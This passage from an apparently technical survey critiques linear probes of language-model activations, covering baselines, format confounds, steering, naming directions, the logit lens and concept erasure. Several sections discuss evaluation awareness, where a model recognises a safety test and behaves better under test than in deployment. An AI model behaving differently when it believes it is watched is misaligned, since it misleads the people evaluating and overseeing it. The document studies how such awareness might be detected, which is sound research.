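A probe that detects only format would easily beat permuted labels and random directions, because format is correlated with the label. Beating these two controls therefore shows that the probe has found a real difference between the groups, but not which difference it has found.

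It may seem odd that a random direction can separate two groups at all. Let δ be the difference between the groups' average activations, Σ the covariance within each group, and n the number of coordinates. Along a random direction of length 1, the squared gap between the average scores is |δ|²/n on average, and the variance within each group is tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all coordinates. The n cancels, which leaves

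d′² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ).

If this ratio is 1/16, d′ is 0.25 and AUROC is about 0.57, or 0.43 if the direction points the other way. Noël, who derives this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 for the prompts in one evaluation-awareness dataset and measured 0.599, counting reversed directions as equally good. Researchers who report the best of many layers should therefore select the best layer for their random directions too.

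### Reading whether a prompt is a test

A model that recognizes a safety test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Asking the model whether it is being tested can suggest a test, so several groups have tried to detect evaluation awareness from the model's activations instead.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen and colleagues fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B on six datasets at 80 layers. The probe that generalized best came from very simple pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair asked the model whether it was aware of being evaluated, and the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe was the mean difference between the activations at the two answers. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results.

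On a set of test-like and deployment-like prompts from an earlier benchmark, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction at the same layer, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. On four datasets for studying deception, it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests, depending on the dataset. They suggested that many safety tests may seem artificial to models.

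The baselines were too weak to support that conclusion. The probe's layer was also chosen from 80 using the benchmark prompts, and the random direction had to use that same layer. Noël trained a classifier on word counts from the same benchmark and got a cross-validated AUROC of 0.993. The test-like prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so words such as "choices" indicated a test-like prompt and words such as "write" indicated a real request. This shows that a direction could separate these prompts well without any representation of being tested. It doesn't make the word-count classifier a better instrument than the probe, because the classifier was trained on the benchmark's labels and the probe wasn't.

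The probe's errors also suggested that it was responding partly to format. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structured or formatted elements. The probe misclassified real users' requests as tests when they resembled benchmark problems, such as a request for the three least common values in a list.

Noël ran a stricter control on directions that Archit Manek had released for four Qwen models. Manek had also built each direction from 204 pairs of answers to the same questions. Noël reversed a random selection of the pairs before averaging them, which kept the questions, layers and method the same but made the labels meaningless. The resulting directions still reached 70–116% of the published scores, depending on the model and prompt format. Scores were measured as the distance of the best layer's AUROC from 0.5. For the largest model, the published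 score of 0.190 was below the control's average in both formats.

### How the framing changes the result

The wording that tells a model it is being tested or deployed also affects the direction. Noël wrote six test framings and six deployment framings and paired every test framing with every deployment framing, using the same tasks in all 36 pairs. The table shows how far the best layer's AUROC is from 0.5 for three of these pairs, all with the same test framing, which describes a trial under human supervision.

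| Deployment framing | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 |

Larger models seem more aware of being tested with the agent framing, but the smallest model seems the most aware with the chat framing. The correlation between score and model size was positive in 21 of the 36 combinations and negative in the other 15. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results were within the range Noël obtained by changing the framing.

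When Noël kept the framings and used a different half of the tasks, the two directions had a cosine of 0.9995. With different framings, the average cosine was only 0.37. Adding test items therefore can't fix a comparison that rests on one pair of framings. Noël estimates that reliably ranking these models would take about nine pairs, if the models really differ as much as their published scores do. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. That figure comes from only four models, but the same general pattern appeared in two other model families.

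### Sixteen matched pairs

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair match in topic, style and length, but one mentions a real user and the other mentions an AI evaluator. The researchers took the mean difference between activations at the last token, at every layer of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

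The study calculated AUROC on two further datasets, the honesty benchmark MASK and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It used two others, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA, along with more WildChat prompts, to set a threshold for measuring accuracy. At the best layer, AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, it fell below 0.5, which means the axis put tests and real conversations in the wrong order more often than not.

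The ten random directions scored close to 0.5. Their average would be close to 0.5 even if individual directions separated the groups, since a random direction is as likely to rank them backwards as forwards. The small variation between the ten scores is better evidence that arbitrary directions did not separate these prompts.

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks and WildChat differ in topic, style and length. They argue that these differences are unlikely to dominate the direction because the 16 pairs were matched. Matching prevents the direction from being fitted to a difference in format, but the direction can still overlap with how the model represents format. MASK and WildChat differ enough for even a small overlap to affect the scores. To rule this out, the researchers would have to match the test prompts as well.

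Nemotron3-49B was an exception. Its last-token AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in the rest, so the researchers also averaged the score over all tokens. The middle layers then separated the two datasets with an AUROC of about 0.3, so the probe tended to score the MASK prompts as more like deployment than the real conversations. A threshold set on GSM8K and TruthfulQA also classified in the wrong direction on MASK. Heidari and colleagues regard this as a real separation whose sign depends on the benchmark. That may be enough for a classifier recalibrated for each benchmark, but an axis for evaluation awareness should keep the same direction across benchmarks.

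They also checked whether the probe score predicted what a model wrote. A second language model rated how clearly each reply to a MASK prompt showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation between these ratings and the probe scores was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models the probe's highest correlation was lower than that of random directions. This is only weak evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of each model's replies got the lowest rating, so the ratings varied little. A model might also recognize a test without mentioning it.

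### The same requests in a different format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied a prompt's format independently of whether it came from a test. Devbunova took benchmark questions from three standard tests and ordinary requests of similar length from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. A language model rewrote suitable requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without adding any mention of a test. Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as test material in a casual format.

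The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests, from the last token's activations at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe in the second column was trained only on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual requests. For the third column, Devbunova trained a probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
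|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test dialogues in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the probe's output depended almost entirely on a prompt's format and showed no sign of its origin. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe responded to the template rather than to formal language in general. Results were similar in all the other layers Devbunova reports in full, including the last.

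The held-out prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe trained on all four groups could have learned to recognize each source. This makes Devbunova's conclusion that the probe learned a signal for context that does not depend on format less certain. The casual test dialogues were also shorter than the other texts, and an opening line from a dialogue gives little sign that it belongs to a test. The rewritten requests may also have contained traces of the model that rewrote them. On two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, neither probe classified any prompt as a test.

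Sofroniew and colleagues removed the main components of neutral text from their emotion vectors. The same control might not solve this problem, because it would remove the benchmark format only if that format also varied strongly in the neutral texts.

### When format is the clue

A defender of these probes could reply that models may recognize tests by their format, since they may have learned to associate numbered questions with four options each with exams. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes several ways a model can recognize a test, including recalling a known benchmark and inferring from context that someone is testing a particular ability. On this view, Devbunova's rewritten requests may have caused the model itself to misclassify them, and the probe correctly detected that mistake.

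A higher score on multiple-choice questions could mean that the probe tracks the model's view of its situation or that it tracks format, so changing the format can't show which explanation is right. A better experiment would keep the format fixed and change what the model has reason to believe. For example, one version of a multiple-choice question could include a convincing explanation that a user wants help with homework, and another could include signs of an evaluation. The score should be lower for the homework version if the probe tracks the model's view of its situation, but should hardly change if it tracks format. It is just as important to test a casual request with convincing signs of an evaluation, which should score high only if the probe tracks the model's view.

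The added text could itself change the score, especially if it contains words such as "evaluation". *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which measured behaviour, shows how to limit this problem. It put different notes before the same prompts and compared each with a note describing deployment. One note avoided the words "test", "evaluation" and "benchmark", and another said only that the service logs replies to improve quality. On harmful prompts, explicitly announcing a safety evaluation shifted the behaviour measure by 13.8, while the note about logging shifted it by 2.5. A probe study could use similar notes, each in several wordings.

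Researchers would also need to know whether the model had accepted the explanation. This would be easiest to check with a model that clearly behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, such as the one Hua and colleagues trained to do so. If the model's behaviour changed with the explanation while the probe score kept following the format, the probe would not be measuring the belief behind the behaviour. If the score and the behaviour changed together in all the combinations, the defender's reply would have much better support.

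### Which instruction will win

Before interpreting their probes, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026, *How Language Models Choose Sides*) measured what known features of the input could predict. They gave models two incompatible instructions, one in the system prompt and one in the user message, such as to reply in JSON (a structured data format) and to reply in plain English. Simple programs checked which instruction each reply followed. The study covered 41 such conflicts, each tested with the instructions in both positions, and used five styles of system prompt, five styles of user message and 50 tasks.

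Llama-3.1-8B obeyed either instruction at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, but it followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. The researchers fitted probes to the model's activations at the last token before the reply to predict which instruction it would follow, using equal numbers of each outcome. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5.

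With permuted labels, balanced accuracy was 0.494 to 0.498. But some conflicts favour one side much more than others, so a classifier can do well just by identifying the conflict. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression to four facts about each prompt: the conflict, the style of the system prompt, the style of the user's message, and which instruction was in which place. This baseline reached 0.800 in Llama. The table compares it with three probes in each model. The discriminant's figures for the other two models come from tokens in the reply, the last one in Qwen and the first one in gpt-oss. Qwen has already written its answer by the last token, so its 0.95 doesn't measure prediction as Llama's 0.97 does.

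| Model | Known features | Mean difference | Logistic regression | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

In Llama, the discriminant scores 47 points above guessing and 17 points above the four known features alone. Balp-Straffon and colleagues rightly use the smaller figure. The mean difference does no better than those features in any of the three models, even though it scores 0.81.

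### Computing what the activations add

Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's gives only a first estimate of what the probe adds, because the two may be right about different prompts. It is better to fit one classifier to the known features and another to the same features plus the probe's score, then compare them on held-out prompts, where any improvement must come from the score.

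Researchers can also compare only prompts whose known features are identical. Suppose a model follows the system prompt in 80 of 100 trials of one conflict and in 20 of 100 trials of another. A probe that only detects which conflict is present can predict the outcome correctly in 80% of all trials. But it gives every trial of the same conflict the same score, so its AUROC within each conflict is 0.5. A probe that contains information about the outcome itself should still separate trials by outcome within each conflict.

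The baseline of 0.800 may also be too low, because the classifier could only add up a separate contribution from each feature. Suppose a model always prefers plain English to JSON and bullet points to numbered lists. The winner then depends on which instruction is in the system prompt, but this arrangement can have opposite effects in the two conflicts, depending on which instruction the researchers listed first. If it does, a logistic regression with one weight for the arrangement would learn nothing, while a lookup table of conflict and arrangement would predict every outcome. The baseline also left out which of the 50 tasks the prompt contained. A richer classifier might therefore explain some of the remaining 17 points.

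Results from the other two models suggest that the probes rely on such features. Probes fitted and tested at the end of the system prompt were still accurate, although the model had not yet processed the user's conflicting instruction. The system prompt reveals which conflict is coming and which instruction is on which side, so the probes could have detected that, but they can't have detected how the model resolved the conflict. Their accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers applied them at later positions.

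The directions also transferred poorly between kinds of conflict, such as from formatting to language. In Qwen, average balanced accuracy was 0.68 within one kind of conflict and 0.50 across kinds, and in gpt-oss-20b it was 0.65 and 0.56. A general axis for whether the model will follow the system prompt should do much better on new kinds of conflict.

### Steering toward the system prompt

The three probe directions in Llama pointed in very different directions. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.02 between the mean difference and the discriminant, 0.07 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between logistic regression and the discriminant. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered with the discriminant and several versions of the logistic regression direction, but not with the mean difference. They added each direction at layer 12 and used four instruction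 conflicts. Because strong steering can make a model repeat itself endlessly, they counted compliance only among coherent replies.

Without steering, 13.2% of these replies followed the system prompt. The discriminant separated the outcomes best, but steering with it raised compliance to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. The researchers also fitted a separate logistic regression to each conflict and averaged the four directions. This average raised compliance to 53.0% at its best strength. At a lower strength it reached 39.5%, while the four directions used individually gave between 11% and 26%. A single logistic regression fitted to all four conflicts together also steered less well than the average.

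In two of the conflicts, steering with the average direction made the model follow the system prompt's choice between bulleted and numbered lists, and between "Hello" and "Greetings", whichever option the system prompt asked for. The JSON result is more ambiguous. Steering produced plain English when the system prompt asked for it, but hardly ever produced JSON when the system prompt asked for that, so part of the effect could be a push toward plain text. For verb tense, steering also worked when the system prompt asked for one tense but not the other, and the checking program counted some future-tense replies as present because they contained no past-tense verbs.

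It matters that steering with the mean difference wasn't tested, because Sadeghi and Becker found that it steered truthfulness much better than the best probes did. In the instruction conflicts, the mean difference predicted the outcome no better than the known features, but we can't infer from this how well it would steer.

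## How a direction gets its name, and when the name is wrong

Researchers usually name a probe direction after the labels they fitted it to, so they may call a direction that separates test-like prompts from ordinary ones "evaluation awareness" even if it mostly responds to format. They can check the name by reading the texts that score highest, or by listing the words in the model's vocabulary that best match the direction. Neither check is reliable by itself. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found common themes in the top-scoring sentences for most of the random directions they tested. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found that the best-matching words were meaningless even though their probes predicted which steps of a model's reasoning mattered.

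### Why a full stop can score high on fear

Suppose a probe fitted to frightening and calm texts gives a high score to a full stop. A full stop isn't frightening, so the probe's name can't describe the token itself. The activation there also carries context from earlier words, and perhaps information the model uses to predict the next sentence. The score could reflect a threat in the sentence that just ended, one from a page earlier, or one likely to come next.

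The score also depends on which texts the researchers compared the frightening ones with, even though they could reasonably call the resulting direction "fear" in each case. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, one for fear and one for storytelling. Frightening stories average (4, 4), calm stories (0, 4) and encyclopedia articles (0, 0), and a full stop in a cheerful story has activation (0, 5). If the comparison texts are calm stories, the mean difference is (4, 0), and the full stop scores 0. If they are encyclopedia articles, the mean difference is (4, 4). Scaled to length 1, this direction gives the full stop a score of 3.5, which is closer to the average for frightening stories (5.7) than to the average for encyclopedia articles (0).

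Any other property that correlates with the label can have the same effect. If the frightening stories have shorter sentences, or more of them take place in hospitals, the direction will probably partly reflect that difference. A full stop after a short, cheerful sentence could then score high. A probe's name therefore describes how researchers labelled the training texts, not the tokens the probe scores.

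A more exact name would include both sides of the contrast, such as "frightening stories minus encyclopedia articles". Such names are clumsy, but they make rival explanations easier to notice. Even an exact name describes only the training texts, so researchers also check what the direction picks out in other texts. Sofroniew and colleagues did this before they settled on the name "emotion deflection".

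### Naming a direction after its top-scoring texts

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, an early language model from Google, and represented each sentence by one final-layer activation of 768 numbers. They then picked single neurons, which are directions with weight 1 on one coordinate and 0 on the rest. For each neuron, they read the ten highest-scoring sentences from each source.

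Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three sources. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about what a song meant. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase.

Two annotators measured how common this was by looking for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top-scoring or randomly drawn sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-scoring sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Across the four sources, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

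This happens mostly because the four sources occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The ten highest-scoring sentences from one source therefore tend to come from the same small neighbourhood at the edge of its region, so they resemble each other whichever direction the researchers chose. The top sentences from another source tend to come from a different neighbourhood and share a different theme. In a two-dimensional example, a cluster of questions about songs at (10, 0) and a cluster of sentences containing dates at (0, 7.5) both score 6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), although they are far apart and unrelated.

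Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. The least ready found 0.56 per direction and the most ready 1.6.

Some directions did have a consistent relation to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by score and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single source, 23–30% of pairings between a neuron and a common word showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four sources. That is still far more than chance would produce across four sources, but most of the relations found in any one source did not hold in all four.

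The experiment covered neurons and random directions, not trained probes. A trained probe is named before anyone reads its top-scoring texts, so a match between the texts and the name is better evidence than a theme someone noticed afterwards. But a match in one source of texts may not hold in others. Researchers can make the check stricter by using several sources and mixing in random texts without telling raters which are which. They should also include texts with middling scores, because the top ten can't show whether the direction ranks texts by how strongly they express the concept.

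### Reading a direction through the vocabulary

The logit lens, published in 2020 under the pseudonym nostalgebraist, applies the model's final matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. This shows which next tokens the model would favour if no further layers changed that activation. Researchers can put a probe's weights w through the same matrix. Each token y then gets the score γ(y)·w, where γ(y) is the vector the model stores for that token, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest a name for the probe's direction.

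Unlike the top tokens for Claude's emotion vectors, those for the importance probes were not meaningful. Nikankin and colleagues trained these probes on five reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. They used correct solutions to mathematics problems that the models could rarely answer without written reasoning. They divided each solution into steps of about a sentence, removed steps that gave away the answer, and kept only as much of the solution as the model needed to answer correctly.

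Next, they used gradients to estimate how strongly each step influenced later ones. They dropped the steps with little direct or indirect influence on the answer and labelled them removable. They then tried deleting the remaining steps one by one, starting with the least influential. They kept a deletion if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and could plausibly have written the shortened text. They labelled the steps that remained important. They left the steps deleted in this second stage unlabelled, so the probes only had to separate the clearer cases.

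The table shows accuracy on HARP, the larger of two problem sets, where guessing would give 50%. Each probe used activations from all layers, averaged over a step's tokens.

| Model | Small neural network | Linear probe | Linear probe, step read without its context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0% | 75.0% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.6% | 77.6% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.5% | 80.4% | 56.7% |
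| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 82.5% | 79.7% | 71.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 81.6% | 79.2% | 71.1% |

The probes did well only with the earlier reasoning, and a regression on surface features such as a step's position and length did substantially worse. Probes trained on labels from a version that tried deletions in random order were about as accurate, so the probes weren't just recovering the gradients. The figures may be a little high, because Nikankin and colleagues report the best test accuracy from any round of training. They also describe splitting steps, not problems, between training and test sets, so steps from the same problem could be in both, and this might have raised the probes' accuracy.

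Applying the logit lens to the linear probe, which has one weight vector per layer, produced no meaningful tokens in any model, problem set or layer. The best matches for one vector included "Haarlem", "Cartoon" and "perfectly", and those for another included "037" and "770".

This has several possible explanations. The final matrix may not suit directions from earlier layers, because later layers can transform them before the model produces its output. A reasoning step can also be important without making any particular next word more likely. All the layers' weights were also fitted together, so one layer's vector may mainly correct for another's.

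Another possible reason is that a probe's weights are a filter rather than a pattern. In the two-coordinate example from the section on truthfulness and sentiment, the pattern was (1, 0) and the discriminant was (1, −0.98), whose second weight only cancels noise. Suppose the model stores "hopeless" as (1, 0) and "harbour" as (0, −1.1). The pattern scores "hopeless" at 1 and "harbour" at 0. The discriminant scores them at 1 and 1.08, so "harbour" ranks first although it is unrelated to the concept. The emotion vectors are based on mean differences, which are closer to patterns, and this may partly explain why their top tokens made sense.

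Meaningless tokens are therefore weak evidence against a probe. Even when the tokens are meaningful, they give only limited support for the probe's name, because a direction for texts about fear would match "afraid" as well as a direction for a frightened speaker would.

### Whether a score describes the text or the model

The title of the importance study claims that reasoning models know what is important, but activations from a different model that had only read the solution predicted the labels about as well as activations from the model that wrote it. A high score may therefore reflect how any capable model would process the step in its context, rather than anything specific to the model that wrote the solution.

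Researchers sometimes want a description of the text itself. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, used probes to detect environmental, social and governance (ESG) content in company reports and news articles. In their dataset, experts labelled 2,000 sentences for each of the three subjects as relevant or not. They placed each sentence inside a fixed instruction and ran it through four unmodified language models. They then fitted a linear probe at every layer except the earliest and combined the layers' scores with a logistic regression.

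The table gives the best accuracy for each method. The fine-tuned classifiers are smaller language models that earlier researchers trained for the task. Hazenoot and colleagues got the models' own answers by asking each model a yes-or-no question about the sentence.

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |
| Linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
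| Separate embedding model | 94.3% | 92.5% | 83.6% |
| Word and word-pair frequencies | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Model's own answer | 93.0% | 83.6% | 84.2% |

The best probes came within 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points of the fine-tuned classifiers. On the same 500 sentences, a probe beat the model's answer for every model and subject, by 6.1 points on average. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that does not appear in the model's response.

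That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison, because the probe was trained on labelled sentences and the model was given none. Part of the probe's advantage could come from learning where the experts set the boundaries between labels. A classifier based only on word frequencies also did better than the best of the models' own answers on social and governance content, though on a different selection of test sentences. A classifier can therefore outperform a model's answers without using any information from inside the model. A fairer comparison would give the model labelled examples in its prompt.

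The result is convincing as a measurement of text. The test compared the probes' scores with experts' labels for what each sentence was about, and they largely matched. But a sentence has the same expert label whichever model processes it and whatever that model does next, so matching the label can't validate a claim about the model's state. The embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers for comparison, did about as well on two of the three subjects. A high governance score on "The board appointed two independent directors" is good evidence that the sentence concerns governance, but it is no evidence that the model approves of independent directors or will mention them in its reply.

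The evidence that probes measure how much ESG content a text has is weaker. The experts gave only yes-or-no labels, so Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of relevant sentences. Scores from probes that average over all tokens had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.93 with the number of relevant sentences. Averaging should produce much of this result even if the probe only separates relevant from irrelevant sentences. Testing whether a probe measures how much ESG content a single sentence has would require human ratings of that amount.

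The instruction around the sentence also affected the results. On governance, the accuracy of probes that read the last token varied by 3 to 5 points across seven versions of the instruction. A probe therefore partly reads the model's response to the instruction, even when the researchers want to measure only the sentence.

### Breaking a probe into examples

A probe direction has thousands of weights, which are hard to interpret individually. Leask and Al Moubayed instead rewrite the direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations, while maintaining performance on the task:

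w ≈ c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + c₁₀h₁₀.

The score of a new activation h is then approximately c₁(h₁·h) + … + c₁₀(h₁₀·h). Each term measures how well h matches one example, multiplied by a weight that can be positive or negative. Researchers can look up the ten texts to see what a high-scoring token should resemble.

A mean difference is already a weighted sum of this kind. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, each positive activation has weight 1/100 and each negative activation has weight −1/100. Nobody can learn much from 200 small contributions, so the gain comes from needing only ten contributions.

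Reading the ten texts can reveal a confound, for example if all the positive ones are exam questions. But each of the activations h₁ to h₁₀ comes from some token and carries that token's context, so the reader still has to guess which property of each text matters. A different set of ten might also reproduce the direction about equally well but lead to a different name. Leask and Al Moubayed warn that linear probes can exploit spurious correlations.

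### Comparing the directions of many probes

If probes for related concepts point in similar directions, that might be evidence that their names are right. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six linear probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each separated one kind of moral content, such as care, fairness or loyalty, from neutral text. The training set for each probe had 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, syntax and topic.

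At a middle layer, the cosines between the weight vectors of the six moral probes averaged 0.26. The cosines between six probes built the same way for non-moral concepts, including tense and sentiment, averaged 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the moral directions are distinct but share a moral component.

These angles also depend heavily on the contrast set. In a further control, the non-moral probes all used one shared pool of neutral sentences, and their average cosine rose from 0.013 to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral probes. The cosine rose because subtracting the same neutral average from each concept gives the resulting directions a shared component. For example, suppose two concepts have perpendicular average activations, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the shared neutral text has average (0, 0, 1). The mean differences are then (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and their cosine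 is 0.5, which comes entirely from the shared subtraction.

The moral probes avoid this problem because each has its own matched neutral sentences, but "moral" may still be the wrong name for what they share. The non-moral concepts have little in common with one another, so low cosines between them are unsurprising. Moral sentences are also more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component could be emotional charge. A better comparison would use six related kinds of emotional but non-moral text. The average cosine also depends on the fitting method. It was 0.41 with mean differences and 0.22 with trained weights.

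Angles between weight vectors are an indirect way to compare what probes measure. The discriminant (1, −0.98) and the mean difference (1, 0) from the earlier example have a cosine of 0.71, but their scores on that example's texts correlate at only 0.48. Nikankin and colleagues found a similar problem when they translated activations from one model into another's space. The translated activations had an average cosine of at least 0.98 with the second model's real ones, but that model's importance probe classified only 50–69% of HARP steps correctly from them, compared with 77–81% from the real activations. The probe may rely on components too small to affect the cosine much. Correlating two probes' scores on the same varied set of texts tests more directly whether they measure the same thing.

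### Wording a finding

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes probing as a test of decodability, meaning whether a restricted type of classifier can recover a property from activations. An accurate sentence about a probe should therefore report the measurement without attributing the named concept to the model. The first row of the table uses invented numbers, and the second uses the importance study.

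| Overclaimed | Accurate |
|---|---|
| The model was afraid when it reached the end of the sentence. | At layer 20, the full stop scored two standard deviations above the average full stop in ordinary text, on the mean difference between frightening and calm stories. |
| The model knows which steps of its reasoning are important. | From a step's activations, a small neural network predicted with 80–83% accuracy whether the step would survive a procedure that deletes unnecessary steps. |

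"Fear score" is a reasonable short name for "the mean difference between frightening and calm stories" if the paper gives the contrast set, layer and token position when it introduces the term. Shortening "the fear score rose" to "the model became afraid" in the abstract is a problem because it turns a measurement into a claim about the model's emotional state.

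## Tests of whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can read information that the model does not use. In BERT, for example, a linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing this information from the last layer did not make the model worse at predicting words. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and measure its behaviour. In such experiments, a confidence direction strongly affected how often a model declined to answer, and a small part of a concept's vector produced most of the vector's effect on what the model reported.

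### Readable, effective and relied upon

Each of the claims in the table needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Experiment | What else could explain a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| The property is readable | Fit a probe and test it on new texts | Something that correlates with the label |
| Changing it changes behaviour | Steer along the direction | General disruption, or another property that the push also changes |
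| The model normally relies on it | Erase the property, or hold it fixed, and see what gets worse | Loss of other information along with it |

Suppose a model's answer depends only on h₁ + h₃. In ordinary texts, h₁ and h₂ both carry the concept, and h₃ is always zero. Only h₁ passes all three tests, because a probe can read the concept from it and both steering and erasing it change the answer. A probe can also read the concept from h₂, but neither steering nor erasing h₂ affects the answer. Steering along h₃ changes the answer, although the model never relies on h₃ in ordinary texts.

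Negative results can mislead too. If the answer depended on the larger of h₁ and h₂, and both had the same value, erasing either one alone would change nothing, even though the model relies on the concept.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from BERT's activations to test whether the model used them. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the reduced activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

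The table shows results for the last layer, with the word visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
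| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Removing part of speech damaged BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions did, but removing phrase boundaries did no damage, even though probes read them well. For grammatical relations, removing the same number of random directions did nearly as much damage, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, it predicted 4.67% of words correctly after either removal.

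Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero (p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues concluded that probing performance doesn't correlate with importance to the task, but six properties are too few to establish this. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of how readable a property is when guessing the most common label already scores 86%, as it does for named entities. If we subtract that guessing baseline for each property from its probe's accuracy, the rank correlation rises to 0.77.

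A comparison of layers is more convincing. With the word visible, probes could read the coarse part of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing it had the largest effect at layer 11, where it lowered word accuracy by about 41 points. A property can therefore be about equally readable at two layers but matter much more at one of them. The phrase-boundary result is also specific to the last layer. With the word hidden, removing the start of phrases did some damage at layers 5 and 7, so BERT may have finished using that information before the last layer.

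The kinds of errors a model makes after an erasure can also show whether the erasure removed the intended information. With the word hidden, removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, the model replaced "and" with "rotate" or "of" with "say". Such errors would be expected if the model had lost information about which part of speech belongs in the gap.

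### What LEACE guarantees

Removing hundreds of directions also does a lot of other damage, so later researchers looked for a smaller edit. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same average activation. The LEACE method (least-squares concept erasure) makes these averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations.

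For two classes, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − Δμ · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·Δμ), with w = Σ_h⁻¹Δμ,

where μ is the overall average and Σ_h the covariance of all the activations. The vector w points in the discriminant direction. LEACE therefore reads the concept with the best linear filter and subtracts it along the mean difference, which is the filter's pattern.

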